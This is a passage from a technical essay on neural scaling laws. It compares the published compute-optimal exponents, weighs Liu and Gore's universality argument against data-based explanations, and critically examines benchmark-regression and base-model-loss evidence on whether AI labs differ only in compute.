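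Other labs have published only how the best model size grows with compute. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. Its researchers found the best model at each budget and fitted a power law for how the best number of training tokens grows with compute, with a printed exponent of 0.53. At 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the fit gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built its largest model with 405 billion parameters. The printed constants give 10.5 trillion tokens at that budget, so the unrounded exponent must have been close to 0.538. The exponents for tokens and model size sum to about 1, so the exponent for model size is about 0.46.

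| Fit | Measure of model size | Exponent of model size in compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Parameters without embeddings | 0.73 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | All parameters | 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 (three methods) |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | Operations per token | 0.45, 0.52 and 0.58 (three datasets) |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Parameters, derived from tokens | 0.46 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2025 | Active parameters | 0.52 (dense), 0.63 (32 experts) |
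| Merrill and colleagues, 2026 | Exact count, derived from α and β | 0.46 |
| Liu and Gore, 2026, Farseer runs | Parameters | 0.52 |

The exponents for dense models are all fairly close to one half, except Kaplan's, which differs because of how parameters were counted and which training settings were used. Differences of 0.05 between labs mean little, since those same choices can change the exponent by far more.

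This agreement is weaker evidence for a shared law than it looks, because two labs can agree on how large a model to train and still disagree about how much training will reduce the loss. Under the additive law, the optimal model size grows as the square root of compute whenever α and β are equal, whatever their size. Krajewski's dense fit has exponents of 0.126 and 0.127, so it splits compute almost exactly as Besiroglu's does. But for ten times the compute, Krajewski's fit predicts a 14 percent reduction in reducible loss, while Besiroglu's predicts 34 percent.

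### An argument for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore argue that current language models all have the same exponents because general features of the models determine the exponents, while data and architecture change only the coefficients. Their argument combines three mechanisms, one each for training time, width and depth.

The mechanism for training time starts with softmax, which turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens (its logits) into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of these exponentials. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model has to spread its logits far apart. We write σ for the size of that spread.

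Once σ is large, most of the remaining loss comes from near ties, where the two best candidates have almost the same score. The share of cases that count as near ties is proportional to 1/σ, so the loss is too. The slope of the loss is then proportional to 1/σ², and gradient descent moves σ at a rate proportional to that slope:

dσ/dτ ∝ 1/σ², so σ ∝ τ^(1/3) and loss ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is "dynamic time", the sum of the learning rates over all updates so far. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, derived the exponent for a single softmax layer. The exponent holds only while σ is large but still well below the spread a perfect model would have. When the correct probabilities are nearly even, the loss falls much faster, roughly exponentially.

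That work located the bottleneck in the output layer. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, located it instead in attention, which also uses softmax. In Pythia-12B, an open model with published checkpoints, the logits of some attention heads kept growing roughly as τ^(1/3) late in training, while those of the output layer did not. The researchers also trained a small model to copy another model's final logits directly, which bypasses the output softmax, and the loss still had a one-third tail. Both explanations give the same exponent, which supports the idea that any softmax can produce it but also means that the exponent alone reveals little about its cause.

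A model's width, the number of dimensions in its internal vectors, affects loss because features stored in fewer dimensions overlap more. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies a toy model that has to store many more features than it has dimensions. If it stores all of them, their vectors must overlap. The average squared overlap in m dimensions is about 1/m, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/m over a wide range of feature frequencies.

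If the same toy model instead stores only the most common features, its loss is the total frequency of the features it ignores. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−a), with a above 1, the loss falls as m^(−(a−1)), so the exponent depends on the data. The argument for a fixed exponent therefore holds only if language models are in the crowded regime.

Measurements on four families of open models gave a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to 1 but about two standard errors below it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, says the measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but don't prove what drives the loss in the whole network. It suggests checking whether overlap predicts how the loss changes when width or feature frequencies change.

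*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) proposes that most layers do similar work and their errors partly average out, so the loss from limited depth falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. If the layers instead acted as small steps along a smooth path, this loss would fall as 1/ℓ³. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that the averaging account does not explain why the layers are similar, and that in a theory of simplified linear attention, the depth exponent depends on the data.

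### From three mechanisms to one sixth

Liu and Gore add the three terms together. When each batch contains new text and the learning-rate schedules are comparable, dynamic time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens D, so

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + E

A Transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed N, the loss is lowest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ), a constant ratio of width to depth. If width and depth grow together, N grows with the cube of the width, so 1/m becomes N^(−1/3). The law is then

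L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_N/N^(1/3) + E

The loss exponents for parameters and tokens are both one third, for unrelated reasons. When compute C is split optimally, parameters and tokens therefore each grow as C^(1/2), and their loss terms both fall as C^(−1/6). At that optimum, the losses from limited training, width and depth are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1.

Liu and Gore tested the predicted exponents against three sets of models. They first fixed the exponents at the predicted values and fitted only the coefficients, then let the exponents vary as a check.

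| Models | Exponents when free | Predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, four models from 70M to 12B | Time: 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Data: 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.33 |
| | Width: 0.87 ± 0.06 | 1 |
| | Depth: 0.97 ± 0.20 | 1 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | Data: 0.349 ± 0.009 | 0.33 |
| | Model size: 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.33 |

The time exponent has the best support. Each Pythia model's loss was measured at 13 checkpoints, and the fitted level at which it would stop falling was subtracted. The remaining losses for all the model sizes lay on nearly the same curve.

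The evidence on width and depth is weaker. The Pythia fit estimates three constants from only six models. The Chinchilla width exponent is about two standard errors too low, and the depth exponent is uncertain enough to be compatible with 0.6 too. In Farseer's models, width is proportional to depth, so their effects can't be separated. Farseer's exponent for model size is also more than three standard errors from one third.

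Liu and Gore also left out the runs that agree least with their formula. They dropped the ten Chinchilla runs with the fewest tokens and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest losses, a fifth of that grid, choosing these cutoffs to minimize the errors of the fitted constants. Some exclusion is reasonable because the theory applies only to well-trained models, but choosing cutoffs this way tends to favor the formula being tested. In Videau and colleagues' held-out tests on the full Farseer grid, a law with interacting terms predicted loss better than the additive form this theory uses.

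The Olmo fits are harder for the theory to explain because their interval for β excludes one third. These runs kept the learning rate constant most of the time, so dynamic time should have been nearly proportional to tokens. Varying schedules, which could explain such a result in other experiments, therefore probably don't explain this one. The smallest models trained on as little as 600 million tokens, and the theory allows a different slope that early in training. Liu and colleagues report in their study of time scaling that checkpoints from earlier Olmo models followed the one-third law within single runs.

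Fits with the same exponents can still give different forecasts. For the reference run of 10²⁴ operations, the Chinchilla fit with separate width and depth terms predicts a loss of 1.946, the fit that combines them into N predicts 1.933, and Besiroglu's constants give 1.960. On Besiroglu's curve, reaching 1.946 would take about 1.8 times the compute, and reaching 1.933 about 3.2 times. The first two fits also give different optimal ratios, 36 and 24 tokens per parameter, though they use the same runs and the same one-third exponents.

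### Exponents from the statistics of the data

The older explanation is that the power law in the loss comes from power laws in the text. Michaud and colleagues proposed a simple version in 2023, the model of separate skills that Merrill and colleagues build on. In this model, the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(a+1)), and a network learns the more common skills first.

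If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned is proportional to N. The total frequency of the skills that remain falls as N^(−a), so α equals a. If every skill takes the same number of examples, D tokens are enough for a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), and the remaining loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). The two exponents are therefore linked by

β = α/(1 + α)

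For the Olmo Transformer, this relation predicts a β of 0.20 from an α of 0.252, close to the fitted 0.21. It predicts 0.26 for Besiroglu's refit and 0.23 for Farseer, but the fitted values are 0.37 and 0.35. Both gaps are much larger than the published errors. Merrill and colleagues caution against relying on the model's exact numbers, and the broader idea behind the model, that the frequencies of skills set the exponents, could hold without this relation.

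Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, derive a data exponent from kernel regression, which fits a function using a fixed set of features. They assume that when the variation in the data is divided into independent directions ranked by strength, the strength of the i-th direction falls as i^(−b). (The paper prints the power as −1/b, but its next step requires −b.) A second constant, s, measures how much the function to be learned depends on the strong directions, which are easier to learn.

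A setting r controls how strongly the method smooths its predictions. Smoothing blurs real detail, which adds an error of about r^(2s), but it reduces the error from fitting noise in n examples, which is about r^(−1/b)/n. The best r balances these two errors, and the total error then falls as n^(−2s/(2s + 1/b)). The error falls faster when b is larger, meaning that variation is concentrated in fewer directions. Bi and Calhoun call data with a small b redundant.

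With b = 2, the exponent is 0.67 if s is 0.5 and 0.33 if s is 0.125. The formula can therefore match almost any published fit unless someone measures b and s for language, and the paper's experiments use synthetic data. The formula also applies to squared error rather than the log loss of language models. Its extension to Transformers assumes that they have the required kind of spectrum.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula with no adjustable constants, so data could contradict it. The formula uses two measured exponents, γ and δ. Uncertainty about the next token falls toward its limit as n^(−γ) when the model can use n earlier tokens, and the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−δ).

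In a sample of D tokens, noise hides any correlation weaker than about D^(−1/2), so the longest distance over which a model can detect a correlation grows as D^(1/(2δ)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the loss falls as D grows, with an exponent of γ/(2δ).

The measured values predict an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written children's stories, and 0.141 ± 0.025 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Both predictions matched the loss curves of small Transformers trained on the two datasets. This is impressive for a formula with no fitted parameters, but it doesn't establish that exponents vary with the text, since the two predictions are only 1.6 standard errors apart. The models could also detect connections over only a few tens of tokens.

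Both values are well below one third. In their paper on attention, Liu and colleagues object that Cagnetta's data analysis ignores the irreducible loss, as Kaplan's did. Liu and Gore are more conciliatory. They propose that the statistics of the text govern early training, while predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that softmax governs later training. If so, frontier training runs would be in the one-third regime for most of training.

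### What the two views predict for labs

Both views mostly predict that two labs training different architectures on similar text will get the same exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad class of deep networks trained on the same dataset have the same exponents and differ only in their coefficients. Liu and colleagues expect mixture-of-experts models to keep the one-third exponent for training time, because routing tokens to experts adds another softmax.

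If one lab trains mostly on code and another mostly on web pages, their curves would still be parallel under the universality argument but would have different slopes under the data-based view. In Bi and Calhoun's theory, however, the source with the flattest spectrum determines a mixture's exponent. If general web text is that source, two labs that both use it would share an exponent even if the rest of their data differed.

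Even if labs had equal exponents, large gaps could remain between them because their coefficients could differ. With an exponent of one sixth, lowering the coefficient by 10 percent has the same effect as using 1.9 times the compute. Liu and Gore describe the variation in coefficients across model families as modest given the uncertainties, but their compute coefficients are 1,486 for Farseer, 1,605 for Chinchilla and 2,964 for Pythia. If the losses were on the same text, the gap between Chinchilla and Pythia would equal a factor of 40 in compute. The losses are on different text, so this factor doesn't measure the recipes' quality, but it shows how far off a forecaster who knew only the exponent could be.

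An experiment to separate the views has to change the statistics of the data while keeping the training recipe the same. Barkeshli and colleagues did this by training two-layer Transformers on real web text, then on text generated by ever simpler language models, and finally on text where each token is drawn from a table based only on the previous token. As the text became simpler, the exponent for model size shifted steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

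They also trained models to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points with random links, which contains no power laws. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size. A power law in the loss therefore doesn't require one in the data, which supports Liu and Gore. The shift in the exponent for model size supports the older view, and the data exponents match neither one third nor Cagnetta's lower values.

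These model-size exponents aren't directly comparable with one third, because the models always had two layers. If only the width m grows, a loss proportional to 1/m gives an exponent of 0.5 when the layers hold most of the parameters and 1 when the embeddings do. That could explain the high value for random walks, but it's a less natural explanation for a steady shift in the exponent between versions of the same language data.

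A more decisive experiment would use one dense Transformer recipe on two large datasets for which Cagnetta's formula predicts clearly different exponents, such as 0.15 and 0.30. It would vary width and depth separately, record dynamic time, and train long enough to estimate each loss floor precisely. If the exponents for time were near one third on both datasets, that would be strong evidence against the data-based view. If one were about twice the other, the universality argument would fail for the models it was meant to describe.

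## The argument that labs differ only in compute and engineering, and a test on benchmark scores

The argument that labs differ only in compute and engineering implies that their coefficients are nearly equal too, or that any gaps are temporary. Its steps come from several people, some of whom work or have worked at these labs.

### The premises

The argument needs four premises.

1. Models trained for long enough on the same data end up the same, whatever their architecture.
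2. Frontier labs train on much the same data.
3. With the data fixed, a better technique only reduces the compute needed for a given result.
4. Good techniques soon spread to every lab.

If all four hold, two labs with equal compute get equally good models, apart from brief leads. Lasting differences then come from how much compute each lab can buy and how efficiently it uses its hardware.

James Betker wrote down the idea of convergence in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023), after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He reports that very different image generators produce the same images once they are large enough and have trained for long enough on the same data. He concludes that architecture, optimizer and settings are only means of delivering compute. The post gives no measurements, and it describes where training ends up, not how fast a model gets there.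 Two architectures could have the same floor in a scaling law but different coefficients and exponents. Frontier runs stop well above the floor. With Besiroglu's constants, the reference run still has 0.14 nats of reducible loss.

Betker concludes that names such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude really refer to datasets. This suggests that the datasets differ, and the premise that labs share data isn't his. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* similarly traces the field's milestones to new sources of data: the ImageNet collection of labeled pictures, the web, human feedback, and programs that check a model's answers. Every lab can use the last three, but labs can filter and mix them differently. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, changing the data mattered far more than changing the architecture.

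Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, that new techniques shift the scaling curve. In his example, a $10 million model solves 40 percent of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. An innovation with a compute multiplier of 2 cuts the cost of the same results to $5 million and $50 million. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. His example uses the same multiplier at both budgets, so it implicitly assumes that the exponents don't change.

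Amodei guesses that these gains total about a factor of four per year, and he argues from that rate that DeepSeek-V3 was not a breakthrough. By his reasoning, a year of normal progress should make a model three to four times cheaper. He also puts V3 about a factor of two behind the best US models, so a training cost about eight times lower would be on trend. The essay includes no data for either factor. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls.

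He also expected US and Chinese labs to adopt DeepSeek's innovations soon. Two months later, he warned about spies, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies* quotes him on "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". A secret could be worth that much if it halved the cost of a $200 million training run. Both statements can be true only if such secrets leak or other labs rediscover them quickly. Leaks are plausible because, as RAND points out, this kind of know-how exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads and is much harder to contain than a model's weights.

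*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, examines how far a lab can get by copying others. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which worked through problems at length before answering, several labs released their own within months, some using several times less compute. But large labs can copy small ones too, and a lab that copies a method still has to spend months on a new training run. Epoch AI concludes that better efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute. The argument needs a stronger claim than this, because compute can be the biggest factor even if labs' recipes differ severalfold in efficiency.

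### When "engineering" covers everything

Amodei describes DeepSeek-V3's innovations as mostly "engineering efficiency", citing its use of mixture-of-experts layers as one example. But those layers change the architecture, and researchers disagree about whether they also change the scaling law's exponents. He also counts new generations of chips as shifts in the curve, so a lab that buys better hardware appears to have a better recipe.

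In February 2026, Amodei defended an even broader view in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He had written it down in 2017 as the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which holds that clever techniques matter very little. He lists seven things that matter, only one of which is raw compute. The others are the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at scale, and two factors related to numerical stability. But labs achieve stability through technique. In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, the largest single saving came from moving a normalization step.

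Raffel (2025), in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, sorts researchers by the stage of development they think matters most, with separate camps for architecture and pretraining data. If all of their work counts as engineering, no measurement could contradict the claim that labs differ only in compute and engineering, because engineering would then include everything labs do with their compute.

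To make the claim testable, "engineering" has to mean only what gets a lab more useful training operations for its money, such as cheaper chips, faster code and fewer crashes. Anything that lowers the loss for a given number of operations is part of the training recipe. The claim then becomes that, at any given time, two frontier labs using the same number of training operations get pretraining losses on the same new text that differ by no more than a doubling of compute would explain, and that any larger gap closes within a year.

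The factor of two is a judgment call. It corresponds to a six-month lead at Amodei's rate of progress, or seven and a half to eight months under two other estimates listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). For the reference run, it is a difference in loss of only 0.017 nats. A lab whose recipe stayed three times as efficient as a competitor's for two years would refute the claim.

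### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for differences between labs in benchmark scores. They define "secret sauce" as a developer's systematic ability to get better performance from the same compute, through better datasets, fine-tuning methods, teacher models or "engineering excellence". Their measure mostly excludes engineering in the narrow sense, because they estimate compute as 6ND, so a lab that gets more operations out of its chips appears to have more compute. If the restated claim is right, secret sauce should therefore differ little between frontier labs.

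The 809 models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. Mertens and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, corrected them for guessing to get a share y between 0 and 1, and fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀ C + δ_period + ν_company + ε_model

The left side is the log-odds of the score, so the score plotted against log compute follows an S-shaped curve. The term δ captures progress shared by all developers and has one value for each of three periods. The term ν is the company's secret sauce, with a separate value for each of ten major developers, and ε is the remainder for each model.

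The fitted β_c is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score from 50 to 69 percent. Any other effect of size x is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.79). By this measure, shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute.

The researchers then used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the explanatory factors in every possible order and averages how much each improves the fit. Training compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores, shared progress about 7 percent, the company 14 percent and the individual model 47 percent. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45 percent. Across four samples, the company's share ranges from 14 to 34 percent.

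These shares depend heavily on which models are in the sample. In this sample, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. If every lab used the same amount of compute, compute would explain none of the variation, however important it was.

### Compute's share at the frontier

The study's headline result, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation. Mertens and colleagues broke down the scores of the best models in the first and last periods. Compute accounts for 77 percent of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88 percent of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

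The table shows how each term of the equation changed between the two models, in log-odds.

| Term | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Training compute, up nearly 5,000-fold | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, from a score of 30.2% to 84.6% | +2.5 |

The negative term means that GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's. Compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed.

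The percentages depend on where one starts counting compute. The published coefficients reproduce both 77 and 88 percent if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ operations, but give 62 and 84 percent if it starts at 10²¹. The percentages also depend on the slope, β_c, which dropped from 0.79 to 0.47 when Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation only to the major developers' larger models. With the lower slope, compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5 points.

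Even an exact figure would be weak evidence on whether labs share a scaling law, because it accounts for the gap between a huge model and a much smaller one, while the claim is about two labs with the same compute.

### Differences between companies and between models

The company effects bear more directly on the claim. Mertens and colleagues measure them relative to small developers and report compute factors from 2.3 for DeepSeek to 60.5 for Microsoft, with Nvidia's marginally higher than Microsoft's. The table gives the factors implied by their coefficients. The last two columns compare each company with Meta, first across all models and then among the major developers' 61 larger models.

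| Developer | Relative to small developers | Relative to Meta, all models | Relative to Meta, larger models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 6.2 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 1.8 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 2.2 | 31 |
| xAI | 13 | 2.8 | 52 |
| 01-AI | 23 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 13 | 9.5 |
| Nvidia | 61 | 13 | Not listed |

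Across all models, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are within a factor of 1.6 of one another, which would fit the restated claim. But none of their effects, nor DeepSeek's, is statistically distinguishable from zero. Given its standard error, OpenAI's factor could be anywhere from 0.2 to about 550. The estimates also change with the sample, as DeepSeek appears half as efficient as Meta in one column and seven times as efficient in the other.

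The equation gives each company a single multiplier that applies at every scale, so it assumes equal slopes instead of testing for them. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the slope changed over time and found no significant difference, but their standard errors are too large to rule out a big change. They had too few models to run the same check for each company.

Models from the same company also vary widely. After removing the company and period effects, the researchers found that major developers' models at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. With the same compute, that is the difference between scoring 50 and 78 percent. Someone who knows only a model's developer, release date and training compute can therefore predict its score only roughly.

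### How much compute the models used

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish the size of their models or datasets, so for 16 models Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The site's *Models Table* lists GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters. The study puts the model's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. A model of that size would need about 120 trillion tokens of training data to use that much compute.

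That figure is almost certainly too high. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent of peak speed, that gives between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Even 100,000 processors running at full speed for 165 days would have performed only about a third of the operations in the study's estimate. With the lower range and the same slope, compute would account for 1.7 to 2.3 of the 2.5 points, though refitting the equation to the smaller compute figures would probably make the slope steeper.

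Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10²⁵ operations gives only 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5. But several of the list's compute figures for closed models come from benchmark scores, so using them to test how well compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular.

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates. Compute remained the largest contributor at the frontier, where the best model was now DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2 percent and 10^25.8 operations. In log-odds, compute contributed 1.5 points of an improvement that the two scores put at 1.8. (The table in the appendix gives a total of 2.5, although its parts add up to 1.2.)

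This check uses too high a compute figure for DeepSeek-V3. The figure matches a calculation with all 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. Counting only the active parameters reduces the compute 18-fold, to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, the reasoning model built on V3. That is about four times what Llama 2 70B used. With the same slope, compute would account for about 0.5 of the 1.8 points, so most of the improvement would have to come from shared progress, DeepSeek's methods or the individual model. The same error probably explains why DeepSeek has the lowest efficiency of the ten major developers.

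The results barely changed in the other robustness checks, in which Mertens and colleagues used different S-shaped curves, finer time periods or a different set of major developers. But none of these checks corrects the compute figures.

### What benchmark scores measure besides pretraining

A benchmark score reflects everything a developer does to a model, including after pretraining. Many models in the sample are fine-tuned, meaning that someone took an existing model and trained it further on selected examples. The researchers found dataset sizes for 211 base models, which underlie 770 models on the leaderboard, and gave each derived model its base model's token count. Two versions of the same base model have the same pretraining loss, so pretraining can't explain any difference between their scores.

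The same problem appears on a second benchmark, MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Compute still accounts for about three quarters of the best models' scores, but the gap between efficient and inefficient models grows from 41-fold to 186-fold. If the gap came only from how well models predict text, it should not depend so much on the subject of the test. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers deliberately targeted mathematics.

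Synthetic data and distillation also distort the results. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the large model's training compute does not appear in the small model's total. The study's example of a very efficient model is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which reached about the same score as Google's Flan UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The study's compute figure for Minitron corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens. Microsoft, the other company with a factor near 60, trained its small Phi models largely on text generated by other models.

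Mertens and colleagues count teacher models and better datasets as secret sauce, so this isn't an error by their definition, but it means that a factor of 60 can't be read as a 60-fold advantage in pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also estimates compute efficiency from scores, leaves out distilled models for this reason. The size of the distortion also depends on the test. Epoch AI estimates that when DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the saving in pretraining compute was severalfold on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and more than a hundredfold on MATH.

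### After March 2025

The sample ends just as labs were changing how they used compute. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because their data did not cover the compute such models use while answering. With those models included, the Shapley shares were unchanged, but progress at the frontier appeared to depend somewhat less on compute.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks even though it probably used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new reinforcement learning methods could achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In a regression of scores on total training compute, that gain would count as OpenAI's secret sauce or as shared progress, depending on how quickly other labs adopted the methods.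 Either way, the regression wouldn't show whether OpenAI's pretraining had improved.

Compute and technique are also hard to separate because labs use compute to find better techniques. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai and found that final training runs used only a small share of each company's research and development compute. Gundlach and colleagues add that techniques whose benefits grow with scale favor the labs with the most compute. A lab with ten times its competitors' compute can therefore run more experiments and benefit more from the techniques it finds. Mertens and colleagues count only the training compute behind each model, so any advantage a lab gains through experiments appears in their results as secret sauce, even if greater compute made those experiments possible.

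## Comparing labs by the loss of their base models

A base model is the version of a model that exists before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so its loss, unlike benchmark scores, reflects pretraining alone. Anyone can measure that loss once the developer has released the weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the company behind Kimi K2) and NVIDIA have released recent base models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released the base models behind GPT, Claude and Gemini, so outsiders can't compare those labs this way.

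Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) applies the method to four open models. Magic, a small startup that wants to automate coding and AI research, published the comparison to show that its own training recipe is better.

### From downloaded weights to a multiplier

The test text has to be new to every model. Magic used code from its own codebase and from private ones it had acquired from other startups, along with recent research papers with few citations. For mathematics, it had a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, write step-by-step solutions to private problems, and kept the solutions with correct answers. Models can learn the quirks of the software that extracts text from documents, so Magic prepared the test text with different software from what it uses for training data. It also dropped any test document that shared a 96-character passage with its training data or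 was too similar overall to a training document.

The next step is to run each model on the text and convert the probabilities to bits per byte, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. Magic ran the open models in two widely used serving programs and on two types of NVIDIA hardware, and found faults in some of the setups. Such a fault can raise a competitor's measured loss and exaggerate Magic's lead. The hosting company Fireworks checked the open models' results in its own software.

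Magic calculated training compute with the 6ND rule, where N is the number of active parameters, excluding token embeddings, and D is the number of training tokens. It counted the parameters in the published weight files and took the token counts from each developer's report.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Operations (6ND) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
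| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.9 billion | 33 trillion | 675 | 9.67 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.3 billion | 32 trillion | 2,410 | 2.55 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 31.7 billion | 15.5 trillion | 490 | 2.95 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 55.0 billion | 20 trillion | 360 | 6.60 × 10²⁴ |

Each open model is one point on a plot of loss against compute. To compare the models with its current recipe, V5, Magic trained V5 at four scales and fitted a curve to the losses. The three largest runs used 1.12 × 10²², 1.58 × 10²³ and 1.63 × 10²⁴ operations. An open model's multiplier is its compute divided by the compute at which the V5 curve reaches the same loss.

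On private code, for example, V4 Pro's loss is 0.202 bits per byte and the published multiplier is 48. Dividing 9.67 × 10²⁴ by 48 puts the point where Magic's curve reaches 0.202 at 2.0 × 10²³ operations. Magic's run at 1.58 × 10²³ operations also scored 0.202, which would give a multiplier of 61 if used directly. Rounding can explain most of the difference, since the losses are given to three decimal places. Between Magic's two largest runs, ten times the compute lowered the loss on code by only 0.008, so a change of 0.001 corresponds to about a third more compute.

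### Code, papers and mathematics

The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte, with Magic's multiplier over that model in brackets. The last column shows the loss of Magic's largest run.

| Text | V4 Pro | V4 Flash | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Magic V5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private code | 0.202 (48) | 0.206 (29) | 0.205 (31) | 0.203 (47) | 0.194 |
| All research papers | 0.404 (45) | 0.415 (24) | 0.421 (41) | 0.406 (35) | 0.383 |
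| Computer science papers | 0.437 (120) | 0.450 (62) | 0.458 (108) | 0.434 (69) | 0.400 |
| Engineering papers | 0.403 (48) | 0.413 (26) | 0.421 (49) | 0.405 (38) | 0.383 |
| Physics papers | 0.422 (29) | 0.433 (16) | 0.440 (29) | 0.425 (24) | 0.406 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.354 (21) | 0.365 (12) | 0.367 (16) | 0.360 (22) | 0.342 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.678 (127) | 0.710 (72) | 0.695 (58) | 0.619 (15) | 0.587 |

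The ranking of the open models depends on the type of text. V4 Pro is narrowly ahead on code and on papers as a whole, but Nemotron is far ahead on mathematical reasoning. Kimi K2 has a lower loss than V4 Flash on code and reasoning but a higher loss on every kind of paper. In Magic's own figures, V4 Pro has a lower loss than Nemotron in five of the seven rows, which contradicts Magic's remark that Nemotron outperforms V4 Pro "across the board". Relative to compute, though, Nemotron does better in every row except mathematics papers, where the two are nearly level.

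The reasoning row needs to be considered separately because its test text is machine-written. Training on a lot of similar text could explain Nemotron's lead and part of Magic's.

Magic also fitted curves for test sets in 167 domains and compared its recipe with the best open model in each. Its training data gave low priority to some subjects, including local news, sports and facts about notable people. In such domains an open model can be more efficient, with a multiplier below 1. A single figure for Magic's advantage therefore depends on how one weights the subjects, and the headline figure of more than ten applies to the kinds of text that Magic set out to predict well.

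### How much of the gap is a better recipe

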